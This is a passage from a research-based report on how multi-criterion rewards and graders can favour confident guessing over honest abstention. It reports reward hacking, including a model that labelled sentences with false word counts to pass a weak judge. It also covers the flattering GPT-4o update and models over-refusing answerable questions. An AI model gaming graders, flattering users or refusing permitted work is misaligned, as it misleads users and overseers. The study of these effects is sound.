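where η is the size of the update. The covariance is calculated over the model's own responses to the same question and then averaged over questions.

The reasoning starts from an idealized update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × combined reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For small η, a response gains probability roughly in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Honesty therefore improves if these above-average responses also tend to score well on honesty, and declines if they tend to score badly. This is a first-order result, so it omits terms in η² and higher powers. Lu and Jiang also give conditions under which it holds for methods such as DeepSeek's, which limit the size of each update.

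The rule can be applied to the question on which the model has a 30% chance of being right, with L = 1 and D = 0.6. Suppose that half of the model's responses are guesses and half are abstentions, and let honesty be 1 for an abstention and 0 for a confident guess. The combined reward averages 0.2 for a guess and is 0 for an abstention. With only two kinds of response, the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in honesty and the difference in reward:

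0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (0 − 0.2) = −0.05.

When the reward is a weighted sum, this covariance is the sum of each criterion's contribution. The penalized correctness score contributes +0.10 and the side reward contributes −0.15, for a total of −0.05, so honesty declines. Without the side reward, the same update would have made honesty more common.

Small differences in reward add up over many updates. With η = 0.1, the share of guesses would grow from 50% to 88% after 100 idealized updates and to 98% after 200. Without the side reward, it would fall to about 2% after 100 updates.

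The covariance also shrinks as either kind of response becomes rare. If a model abstains in only 1% of its responses to the question, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no abstentions, and those groups can't change how often the model abstains. A model that has almost stopped admitting uncertainty may therefore be slow to start again, even after the developer corrects the reward.

### Training on accuracy, clarity and conciseness

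Lu and Jiang trained small open models on mathematics problems with three yes-or-no rewards of equal weight. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a boxed final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far. Lu and Jiang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each reward alone, to separate the effect of combining rewards from the ordinary instability of training.

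| Reward used in training | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 89.3% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| All three | 35.9% | 99.2% | 113 |

Training with all three rewards left the model 17.6 points less accurate than training with the accuracy reward alone. Results were similar early on, but accuracy then fell 14 points from its peak under the combined reward, compared with 6 points under the accuracy reward. Responses also became much shorter under the combined reward. But the criteria didn't always conflict. Clarity rose to 89% when accuracy was the only reward, which the covariance rule would explain if correct responses also tended to have a boxed answer and visible steps.

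Lu and Jiang call this kind of decline cross-objective interference. They count it when one criterion falls from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improves. On the mathematics problems, they tried ten ways of combining the rewards on each of three models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the criterion that fell. The rate depended heavily on the model, with interference in 18 of the 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5 models and 1 of the 10 on the newer Qwen3.

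The problem also appeared outside mathematics. In a programming task, the share of working programs fell from 57% to 42% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In a summarization task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and lost most of their content.

The covariance rule accounted for only some of these declines. In an instruction-following test, the helpfulness score was a word count, capped at 150 words. Its covariance with the combined reward was negative for about 42% of the training prompts, and the score ended slightly lower than it began. But on the mathematics problems, accuracy's covariance was negative for almost no prompts, and accuracy still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang explain that the rule applies to a single update, not a whole training run. A negative covariance is therefore a useful warning, though a score with a positive covariance can still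 fall during training.

Another experiment used a controller that raises a criterion's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target, accuracy's share of the total weight rose to 74%, and final accuracy rose from about 36% to 44%. This recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and conciseness fell from 96% to 86%.

None of these experiments measured abstentions, but the clarity reward shows how a side reward for answering can arise by accident. A wrong answer in a box earns the clarity point if the response has visible steps, and also the conciseness point if it is short. A bare "I don't know" can earn only the conciseness point. A wrong answer that meets both conditions therefore gets a side reward of 1, the same as the reward for correctness. Someone who wanted clear mathematical writing could easily choose this rule without thinking about abstentions.

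### How far the covariance rule reaches

Forecasting a reward's effect before training is a more demanding test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for changes to a reward model in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They raised or lowered how much it rewarded features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. They then sampled responses from six partly trained models, scored each response with the old and new reward models, and calculated how each feature varied with the change in reward. They fixed all the forecasts before starting 54 training runs.

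The covariance method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave the same sign in all six models. It explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 training steps, while a method that used only the new values of the edited features explained 50%. The two methods differed mainly on response length, which nobody had deliberately rewarded but which changed along with the formatting.

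Abstentions are usually short and need no headings or lists, so a change that makes a reward model score formatted responses higher might make abstentions less common, even if no one intended it. Developers could use the method of Wang and colleagues to check for this before training, provided that the sampled responses include some abstentions.

Its forecasts of overall quality were reliable for a shorter time. Wang and colleagues ranked the edits by how much each would widen the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. Over the first 30 training steps, the ranking was almost right (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the order of the artificial edits had reversed, although real upgrades to the reward model kept their order. Developers would therefore need to repeat the calculation as the model changes.

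The rule also covers behavior that no criterion measures. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) give the same formula, which biologists call the Price equation and use to describe natural selection. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. The hints were right in 10% to 90% of cases, depending on the training run.

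When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every hint in a later test, where all the hints were wrong. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, it showed almost no tendency to follow hints in the test. The questions had four options, so hints that were right half the time were twice as accurate as blind guessing. Following them was therefore associated with being right, and training made it more common.

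A reward can thus have unwanted side effects even when it has only one criterion. If correct answers tend to be worded confidently in training, confident wording could become more common in the same way and spread to questions that the model gets wrong. Soubki and colleagues didn't test this, and without separate training runs it would be hard to tell this effect from that of a side reward.

### Why one criterion can dominate the others

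Weights don't fully determine how much influence each criterion has, because a score can only affect training if it differs between responses. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that in a summed reward the criterion with the largest variance dominates the training signal. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between a criterion and the signal is

the criterion's standard deviation / the standard deviation of the total.

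If two criteria have standard deviations of 1 and 5, these correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. The model learns almost entirely from the score that varies more, even if both have the same nominal weight.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more and came to dominate. After training, one model produced simple English sentences with no Japanese, one of which scored 0.99 for readability. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 15% to 69%.

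The proposed remedy standardizes each criterion separately before adding the results, so that equally weighted criteria have roughly equal influence. This reduced the share of output in the wrong language to 6%. Under the original method, a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced the share to about 1%, but using such a penalty requires the developer to know about the loophole.

A criterion can also dominate because it is easier to satisfy. Liu and colleagues trained models on difficult mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. A small model reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. In a larger model, lowering the weight of the length reward to three quarters or half of its original value made little difference to how often responses were too long, and only lowering it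 to a quarter had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct, which is one form of gated reward, prioritized correctness more reliably than lowering the weight.

Halving the weight of helpfulness would halve its contribution to D in the threshold formula, but these results suggest that the trained model's behavior might change much less. In the birthday example, the behavior would not change at all, because every date is wrong and the side reward is the only difference between guessing and abstaining.

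Standardizing each criterion separately doesn't solve that problem, and it can weaken an error penalty. With the same 15 wrong dates and one abstention, but now a penalty of 1 and a side reward of 0.1, an ordinary sum gives each wrong date −0.9 and the abstention 0, so training strongly favors the abstention. If the two criteria are standardized first, the abstention gets +3.9 from correctness and −3.9 from the side reward. These cancel exactly, even though the penalty was ten times as large as the side reward. If the criteria have different weights, the one with the larger weight determines whether training favors the abstention, whatever the values of L and D.

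That calculation applies the formula of Ichihara and colleagues to a case they didn't test, but the result is consistent with a limitation they acknowledge. They say that giving criteria equal influence is reasonable when the criteria are equally important and differ only in scale, but not when one has priority or less reliable scores. Standardization therefore suits translation, where both scores should count, better than it suits a reward whose developer deliberately chose a large error penalty.

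### When more criteria make hacking harder

Separate scores can also make a reward harder to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that a model has fewer shortcuts if it must do well on several attributes at once. For example, a long, repetitive response might get a high reward from a reward model that predicts only overall preference, but it would do worse if another score measured verbosity.

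Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether combining several scores into one reward limits reward hacking. They averaged an overall preference score with scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and used the average as the reward in reinforcement learning, on prompts unlike those the reward models had learned from. A second, larger reward model stood in for human judgment. When hacking occurs, the training reward rises while the larger model's score stalls or falls. In this test the larger model's score rose steadily, and the combined reward outperformed two earlier remedies, including one that separated only quality from length.

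The combination did less well, however, in a test that used the reward to pick the best of many responses, where it fell behind a model of overall preference alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think this happened because the attribute model was weak, since detailed ratings are harder to collect than simple preferences. On a standard test of reward models, one attribute model scored 50.6 out of 100, while a model trained only on preferences scored 68.2. Averaging accurate scores with inaccurate ones can therefore cancel the benefit of having more criteria.

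Training both kinds of scoring on a shared network worked better. The stand-in's score then rose in both tests, and the overall preference score alone did about as well as the average of all the scores. This suggests that much of the benefit came from what the network learned from the detailed ratings, rather than from adding them together. The result therefore doesn't contradict Lu and Jiang, who studied what happens when a model optimizes a sum of rewards, most of them simple rules. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, studied how well a reward model measures quality.

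This result may not extend to confident guessing. The stand-in was trained on preferences, so it could reward a confident guess if people prefer one to an admission of uncertainty. The theoretical explanation also assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference, but a score for admitting uncertainty might fall as preference rises.

How often two criteria agree also depends on the training data. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair of responses consistent if the preferred one scores higher on every criterion. In HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, 60% of pairs were inconsistent on helpfulness and harmlessness. They further trained a harmless model on preferences for helpfulness, using a method that learns directly from the pairs instead of from a separate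 reward. The share of harmless responses fell from 90.4% to 56.5%.

With only the consistent pairs, the share of harmless responses stayed at 91.0%, but the model's helpfulness win rate against a reference model rose only from 35.9% to 43.4%, compared with 72.3% for the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may be the reason. A pair in which people prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know" would be inconsistent in the same sense, because helpfulness would favor one answer and honesty the other. Removing such pairs would reduce the conflict, but the remaining data might contain few examples of how to handle uncertainty.

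Whether a combined reward encourages guessing depends less on the number of criteria than on how each one scores a wrong answer relative to an abstention. With L = 1 and D = 0.6, the threshold is 0.2. Adding a truthfulness score that subtracts another point from every wrong answer would raise the threshold to about 0.47. Adding a thoroughness score that gives every answer, right or wrong, 0.3 more than an abstention would instead lower it to 0.05.

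## How helpfulness, user approval and policy rules score an admission of uncertainty

Each criterion that OpenAI combines with correctness can raise or lower D, the side reward for answering. Most of the evidence on which they do comes from open reward models, language models used as judges, and experiments with people, rather than from the graders that companies use in training.

### Helpfulness judges and hedged answers

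A bare "I don't know" doesn't meet the user's request, so a grader that considers only helpfulness has little reason to score it well. Kalai and colleagues interpret the WildBench rubric as scoring it even lower than an answer with factual errors. A hedged answer is a better test of whether a grader is biased against admitting uncertainty, because "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1953" gives the user the same date as "It was 1953."

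*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) ran this test on five language models widely used as judges. The experiment used 2,000 answers to factual questions, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added phrases of certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure") to each answer, and human annotators corrected the results. Each judge then saw the question, a reference answer and the response, and judged only whether the response was correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

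| Judge | No added phrase | Phrase of certainty | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Four of the five judges gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt, and none gave extra credit for stated certainty. Plain statements, the form a confident guess takes, did best. The size of the effect varied with the material as well as the judge. On correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points instead of 19.

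The bias could also reverse a ranking of models. When Llama-3-70B compared responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, it chose the stronger one's 58.6% of the time. Adding phrases of doubt to the stronger model's responses cut this to 22.8%. These judges are old, and the larger ones were generally steadier, so current judges may well do better. Nine human judges, who also had the reference answers, did much better than the models, correctly judging 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones.

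In training, even a slight preference for plain wording can matter. Suppose that 16 sampled responses all give the same date, eight of them plainly and eight with a hedge. All 16 get the same correctness score, which cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average. If the judge scores plain wording just 0.01 higher, DeepSeek's group arithmetic gives each plain answer a push of +1 and each hedged answer a push of −1, whether the date is right or wrong. Random variation in the judge's scores would weaken this push.

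### What people prefer

People can like an answer that they doubt. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions with prepared responses. Each participant saw equal numbers of true and false answers. In four of the five groups, two or four of the responses were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or something close to it. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and also rated the accuracy of the answers.

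Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, so they had some sense of which were wrong. They were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. The published averages imply satisfaction ratings of about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false answers and 1.2 for refusals without an explanation.

If a developer used these ratings as the reward, a true answer would score about 2.5 points more than a refusal and a false one about 1.8 more, so guessing would score higher however unlikely the guess was to be right. To make the model refuse whenever a guess had less than a 50% chance of being right, the developer would have to deduct about 4.3 points for each false answer, which is more than the four points the whole scale spans.

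Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. In the groups with two refusals, satisfaction with the refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system added that it had found too little information, or conflicting information. That rise would lower the necessary deduction to about 2.9 points. In the groups with four refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

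The participants hadn't chosen the questions, and the answers had no consequences for them. Someone who had acted on a false answer might rate it much lower. But chatbot users also often rate a response before they find out whether it is true, so the experiment may resemble real feedback in this respect.

The result is compatible with the fairness of the nine human judges, who had a reference answer and decided only whether the response was correct. Nahar and colleagues' participants had no reference answer and reported how satisfied they were. Developers might therefore be able to reduce the side reward by giving raters a reference answer and asking about correctness, although many real requests have no reference answer.

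### Reward models that favor confident wording

Zhou and colleagues (2024) partly blame training from human preferences for language models' overconfidence, because people "prefer" more certain responses, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) recounts. Leng and colleagues (2024) attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses and found that reward models favored responses with high ratings, whether or not they were right.

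The bias has survived in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers and compared the scores. A sound reward model that knows the subject should rank the four versions in this order:

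plain right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong.

All five got the end of this order backwards, significantly preferring plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

In another test, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then checked whether that label tended to be higher on questions where the model had picked the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst.

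Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty for hedging inside the reward models. They computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removed the component of the activity along this difference. Afterwards, the models tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording higher where they didn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Much of the penalty therefore seems to have been a reaction to wording, which could be removed without making the models worse at judging quality.

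They didn't train language models with the repaired reward models, so the effect on guessing is unknown. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect the pressure of training toward another. The biases it lists in current reward models include preferences for overconfidence, agreement with the user and invented supporting details. Training with a repaired reward model might therefore stop rewarding a language model for sounding certain but still reward it for making up details.

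### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update after users complained of constant flattery. The company's reward already combined several criteria, and the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when the company assessed it separately.

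Two added reward signals can together make a flattering reply outscore an honest one, even if neither would alone. Suppose the main reward scores the honest reply 0.5 higher, while two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. Adding either signal alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.2, but adding both puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. The real case was more complicated, because OpenAI's other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, which aren't rewards.

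According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, some testers found the model slightly "off" before release, but OpenAI went ahead with the update because users had responded well in A/B tests, which show different versions to different people. User approval was therefore both part of the reward and part of the evidence that the reward had worked. A/B tests of user approval can't reveal that a model has learned to please people at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

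This is only indirect evidence about guessing, since the complaints were about flattery. It is relevant because an honest reply sometimes has to disappoint the user. Fein and colleagues found a similar weakness in their five reward models. They selected questions on which a model normally ranked the right answer first, then had the user suggest a wrong one. The models favored agreeing with the user on 24% to 63% of these questions, depending on the model. If a user suggests a date and asks for confirmation, "I don't know" may score lower than "yes" for the same reason.

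### Policy rules on both sides

A written policy can rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, as OpenAI's guidelines for its models do. Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's ranking "vague". According to the formula with D, a combined reward follows the ranking only if the error penalty L is larger than D, but the ranking still allows a guessing threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study ranked true answers first, false answers second and refusals last, whereas OpenAI ranks refusals above false answers. A developer who adds user satisfaction to a reward based on OpenAI's ranking therefore combines two criteria that both favor correct answers but conflict on whether a false answer is better than none.

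The guidelines, called the Model Spec, aren't a reward formula. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes them as a "north star" toward which OpenAI is still moving its systems, and says they set default behaviors on subjects including honesty and factuality. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. The right response to a question may therefore depend on the setting. In a quiz game, for example, a user or developer could reasonably ask for a best guess, and a grader without access to that request would misjudge the answer.

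*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) creates training data with a rule that compares candidate responses to a question about a given text. The rule prefers an abstention to any attempt at an answer when the text doesn't contain the answer, and an attempt to an abstention when it does. It considers faithfulness to the text and correctness only when both responses attempt an answer. The rule produced 1,220 training pairs from 100 questions, each with six versions of the text.

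This rule clearly favors abstaining when the text lacks the evidence. But when the text contains the answer, a wrong answer scores higher than "I can't tell", so the model gets no credit for admitting that it couldn't find or understand the answer.

Other rules discourage models from declining to answer, for good reasons. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. Safety training can also cause too many refusals, by teaching a model to refuse requests that only look dangerous. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) try to prevent this by including harmless requests in training and rewarding helpful answers to them. That reward is the average of two scores, one from a language-model judge and one from a reward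 model in the Skywork family. Fein and colleagues found that five reward models penalize hedging, and three of those five were Skywork models.

A rule against needless refusals can also penalize honest abstentions by accident. A grader instructed to deduct points for refusing harmless questions could easily deduct them for "I'm unable to answer that question" even when the model doesn't know the answer.

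*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) examines what happens when a single reward model learns criteria that conflict over refusals. The researchers trained 54 small reward models on human preferences, a third for helpfulness, a third for harmlessness and a third for both. They then tested each model on requests that should be answered and requests that should be refused.

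| Preferences used in training | Favored an answer when it was right to answer | Favored a refusal when it was right to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

The models trained on helpfulness alone favored answering almost any request, which is consistent with a positive D. On each test, the models trained on both criteria did worse than the models trained only on the criterion it measured.

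Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to neurons, the individual units of a network. About half of the neurons that mattered most for one criterion also mattered for the other, compared with 30% in a random selection. When they switched off these shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one criterion lowered accuracy by at most slightly more than a point. Copying activity from the two kinds of specialist model into a mixed model's shared neurons tended to push its verdicts on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions.

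The models were small and the refusals concerned safety, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a commercial reward model would score "I don't know". But the experiment shows that criteria can conflict before any developer chooses weights for them. If one reward model learns several preferences at once, how it balances them depends on its training data and is hard to infer from the single score it produces.

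### Whether users would leave a model that abstains

Companies have a commercial reason to keep an extra reward for answering, since users may switch to a rival if a chatbot often declines to answer.

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured part of this effect using records of real conversations. Because language models generate words partly at random, the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users wrote another message after refusals and after answers. The data covered 15 models, some of them in two sets of records, and yielded 13 precise estimates. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect; for GPT-4.1-mini, the estimated drop was only 0.2 points, with a narrow margin of error.

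Refusals do worse in direct comparisons. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%.

Both results bear only indirectly on admissions of ignorance. Kireyev's sample contained only requests that a moderation system had rated as at least slightly risky, and a user who can't get forbidden material may react differently from one who learns that the model doesn't know a date. Writing another message is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, since a user who gets a complete answer may have no reason to write again. In one case refusals seemed to increase further messages, apparently because persistent users kept retrying the same request.

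Nahar and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the opposite view. After the 18 questions, participants rated the system as a whole on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it again. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though people had strongly disliked the individual refusals. But participants with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale, and they were worse than others at telling its true answers from its false ones.

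This reassurance may not hold at higher refusal rates. No participant saw the system refuse more than 22% of the questions, whereas GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered in Kalai and colleagues' test. Participants also didn't rate the refusing system's answers as more accurate than those of the system that never refused, so a company can't assume that users will notice when a model has become more careful.

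A stronger reply to the objection is that user satisfaction is a poor guide where errors do serious harm. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions that had no answer, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases. They argue that in medical, legal or security work, such an answer can do far more harm than a refusal that annoys the user. A developer could set a high error penalty for a product used in such work and a lower one for casual conversation. Setting the penalty for a general-purpose chatbot is harder, because its users ask both kinds of question.

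A hedged answer could satisfy people who want a response without hiding the risk that it is wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* mentions a study in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. Nahar and colleagues cite work finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people rely less on a model's answer. This protects users when the answer is wrong, but it can also lead them to disregard a correct one. Hedging would therefore be most useful if a model did it mainly on the answers it was likely to get wrong. Llama-3-8B rejected about half of the correct answers that were hedged, so a grader like it would make this hard to teach.

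## Whether confident guessing is reward hacking

Whether confident guessing counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. It resembles reward hacking because a grader that scores a plain wrong answer above a hedged one rewards something its designers presumably didn't want. In its post on confessions, OpenAI lists confident guessing, sycophancy and reward hacking as three separate effects of combining many considerations in one reward. Other researchers define reward hacking broadly enough to include all three.

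### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It involves two rewards: a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and a proxy, which training uses in its place. A policy is a way of behaving, such as "answer every question". If J is the average total reward that a policy earns, the two rewards are hackable when there are policies π and π′ for which

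J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that earns one point of true reward each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although it earns half the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it causes problems when the omitted things can outweigh something the proxy counts.

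Binary grading does not penalize errors. Suppose the designers' true reward subtracts a penalty L = 1 for each wrong answer, and a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Switching from "I don't know" to a guess raises the expected binary score from 0 to 0.3 but lowers the expected true reward from 0 to −0.4, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Even if the proxy includes the right penalty, an added reward for answering can make the pair hackable, because it lowers the confidence a model needs before guessing scores better than abstaining.

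The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Even a slightly wrong penalty therefore makes the proxy hackable. If the true penalty L is 1 and the proxy uses 1.1, a guess with a 51% chance of being right has a true value of +0.02 and a proxy value of about −0.03. Abstaining instead of guessing then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, which fits the definition of hacking even though few people would call it that.

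*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, with a correction, a second and more encouraging theorem that a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. But developers may still not find one. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it covers any decline that could happen, not only those that training is likely to cause.

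*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by what happens to a particular model. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, which serves as the starting point. Suppose a model answers half of all questions, gets 60% of those right, and abstains on the rest. With L = 1, its average true reward is 0.1. If binary rewards then teach it to answer everything, and it gets only 10% of the additional questions right, its true reward falls to −0.3, which counts as hacking.

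Now suppose the same training also improves the model's reasoning, so that it gets 90% of the first half and 30% of the second half right. The true reward rises to 0.2, so this isn't hacking under the definition, even though the model would earn 0.4 if it abstained on the second half. If the base model already answered every question, the trained model's guessing might not count as hacking either, since training would only have failed to remove it. Pretrained models often answer whatever they are asked, so the choice of base policy can determine whether guessing counts as hacking.

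### Guesses, errors, flattery, lies and tampering

Neither definition mentions what the model has learned about whether its statements are true. Distinguishing confident guessing from other behaviors that can earn an undeserved score requires that information.

| Behavior | Model's estimate that its statement is true | Why it can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | High | The grader makes the same mistake or doesn't check |
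| Confident guess | Low, but the wording hides this | The statement may be right, or it looks helpful |
| Sycophancy | Anything from high to zero | The user or rater likes it |
| Deliberate lie | Close to zero | The falsehood wins approval or conceals a failure |
| Tampering with the grader | Irrelevant | The model has changed the process that produces the score |

The "estimate" in the middle column could be an internal signal or the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same answer. It doesn't have to be a conscious belief.

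A guess, unlike a lie, might be true. A model that guesses September 10 as a stranger's birthday isn't concealing a better answer, but it misleads the user by sounding certain. Sycophancy can involve guessing or lying, because a model that confirms a date the user suggests may have no evidence either way or may have good evidence that the date is wrong. People can also object to sycophancy when no fact is in dispute, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

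Tampering is easier to tell apart from guessing because it corrupts the source of the reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. A confident guess leaves the grader intact, and a binary checker applies its rule correctly to every guess. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and they consider the usual boundary between it and other hacking imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering.

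### Hard cases

Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess because only correct answers earned credit, so its guesses were what they had asked for. The true reward in that setting had no penalty for errors, so the proxy and the true reward agreed. The same guess in a reply to a patient could be a serious failure. We therefore can't tell whether a guess is reward hacking from the text alone, without knowing what the designers or users wanted.

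Suppose a wrong date appears throughout the training text, and both the language model and the reward model have learned it. Giving that date raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the formal definition of hackability applies. But the language model believes the date, so it isn't guessing or deceiving anyone. An error penalty wouldn't help, because the reward model would penalize the right date. Fixing the problem requires correcting the reward model or supplying better information.

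Suppose a model answers a history question correctly, then cites a journal article that doesn't exist, because raters prefer answers that look well researched. This is further from honest guessing than the birthday example, because an invented title almost never matches a real article, while a random date is occasionally right. Nearly all of the extra reward therefore comes from how the answer looks. But a model can also misremember a real reference. Asking for the reference several times would help to distinguish a misremembered reference from an invented one.

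*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of false word counts from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak language model as the judge. The model being trained had to write a letter by a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, it noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it "should approximate but may not be exact". It then ended its sentences with the labels (12) and (18).

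In the English version that OpenAI published, the first three sentences have 11, 19 and 20 words but are labeled 12, 18 and 12. The judge was bad at counting, so labels could make a failed letter pass. As training continued and the model learned tricks like this, the judge got worse at detecting failures.

The example resembles a confident guess in that the model is unsure of its counts and writes them down as fact. But the labels are useful only to someone checking the task, not to a reader of the letter. That makes them a clearer case of hacking than a guessed birthday, which at least attempts to answer the user. It is less certain that they are lies. When OpenAI later asked for a report on the letter, the model admitted that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words. So the model could detect the failure on review, but this doesn't show that it had noticed while writing.

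### Is the model or the reward at fault?

People who call confident guessing reward hacking judge it by what the designers intended. The designers of a factual question-answering system don't want it to make up birthdays, so a model that earns reward by doing so has found a gap between what the score rewards and what it was meant to reward. On this view, it doesn't matter that the grader followed its own rule, because graders do that in most cases of reward hacking.

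Those who blame misspecification argue that the model is doing what the grading rule openly rewards. Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing is always the best response under binary grading, and a careful reader of the rule could see this without finding a hidden loophole. Likewise, a student who guessed on the old SAT after ruling out an option was responding to the scoring rule, not cheating.

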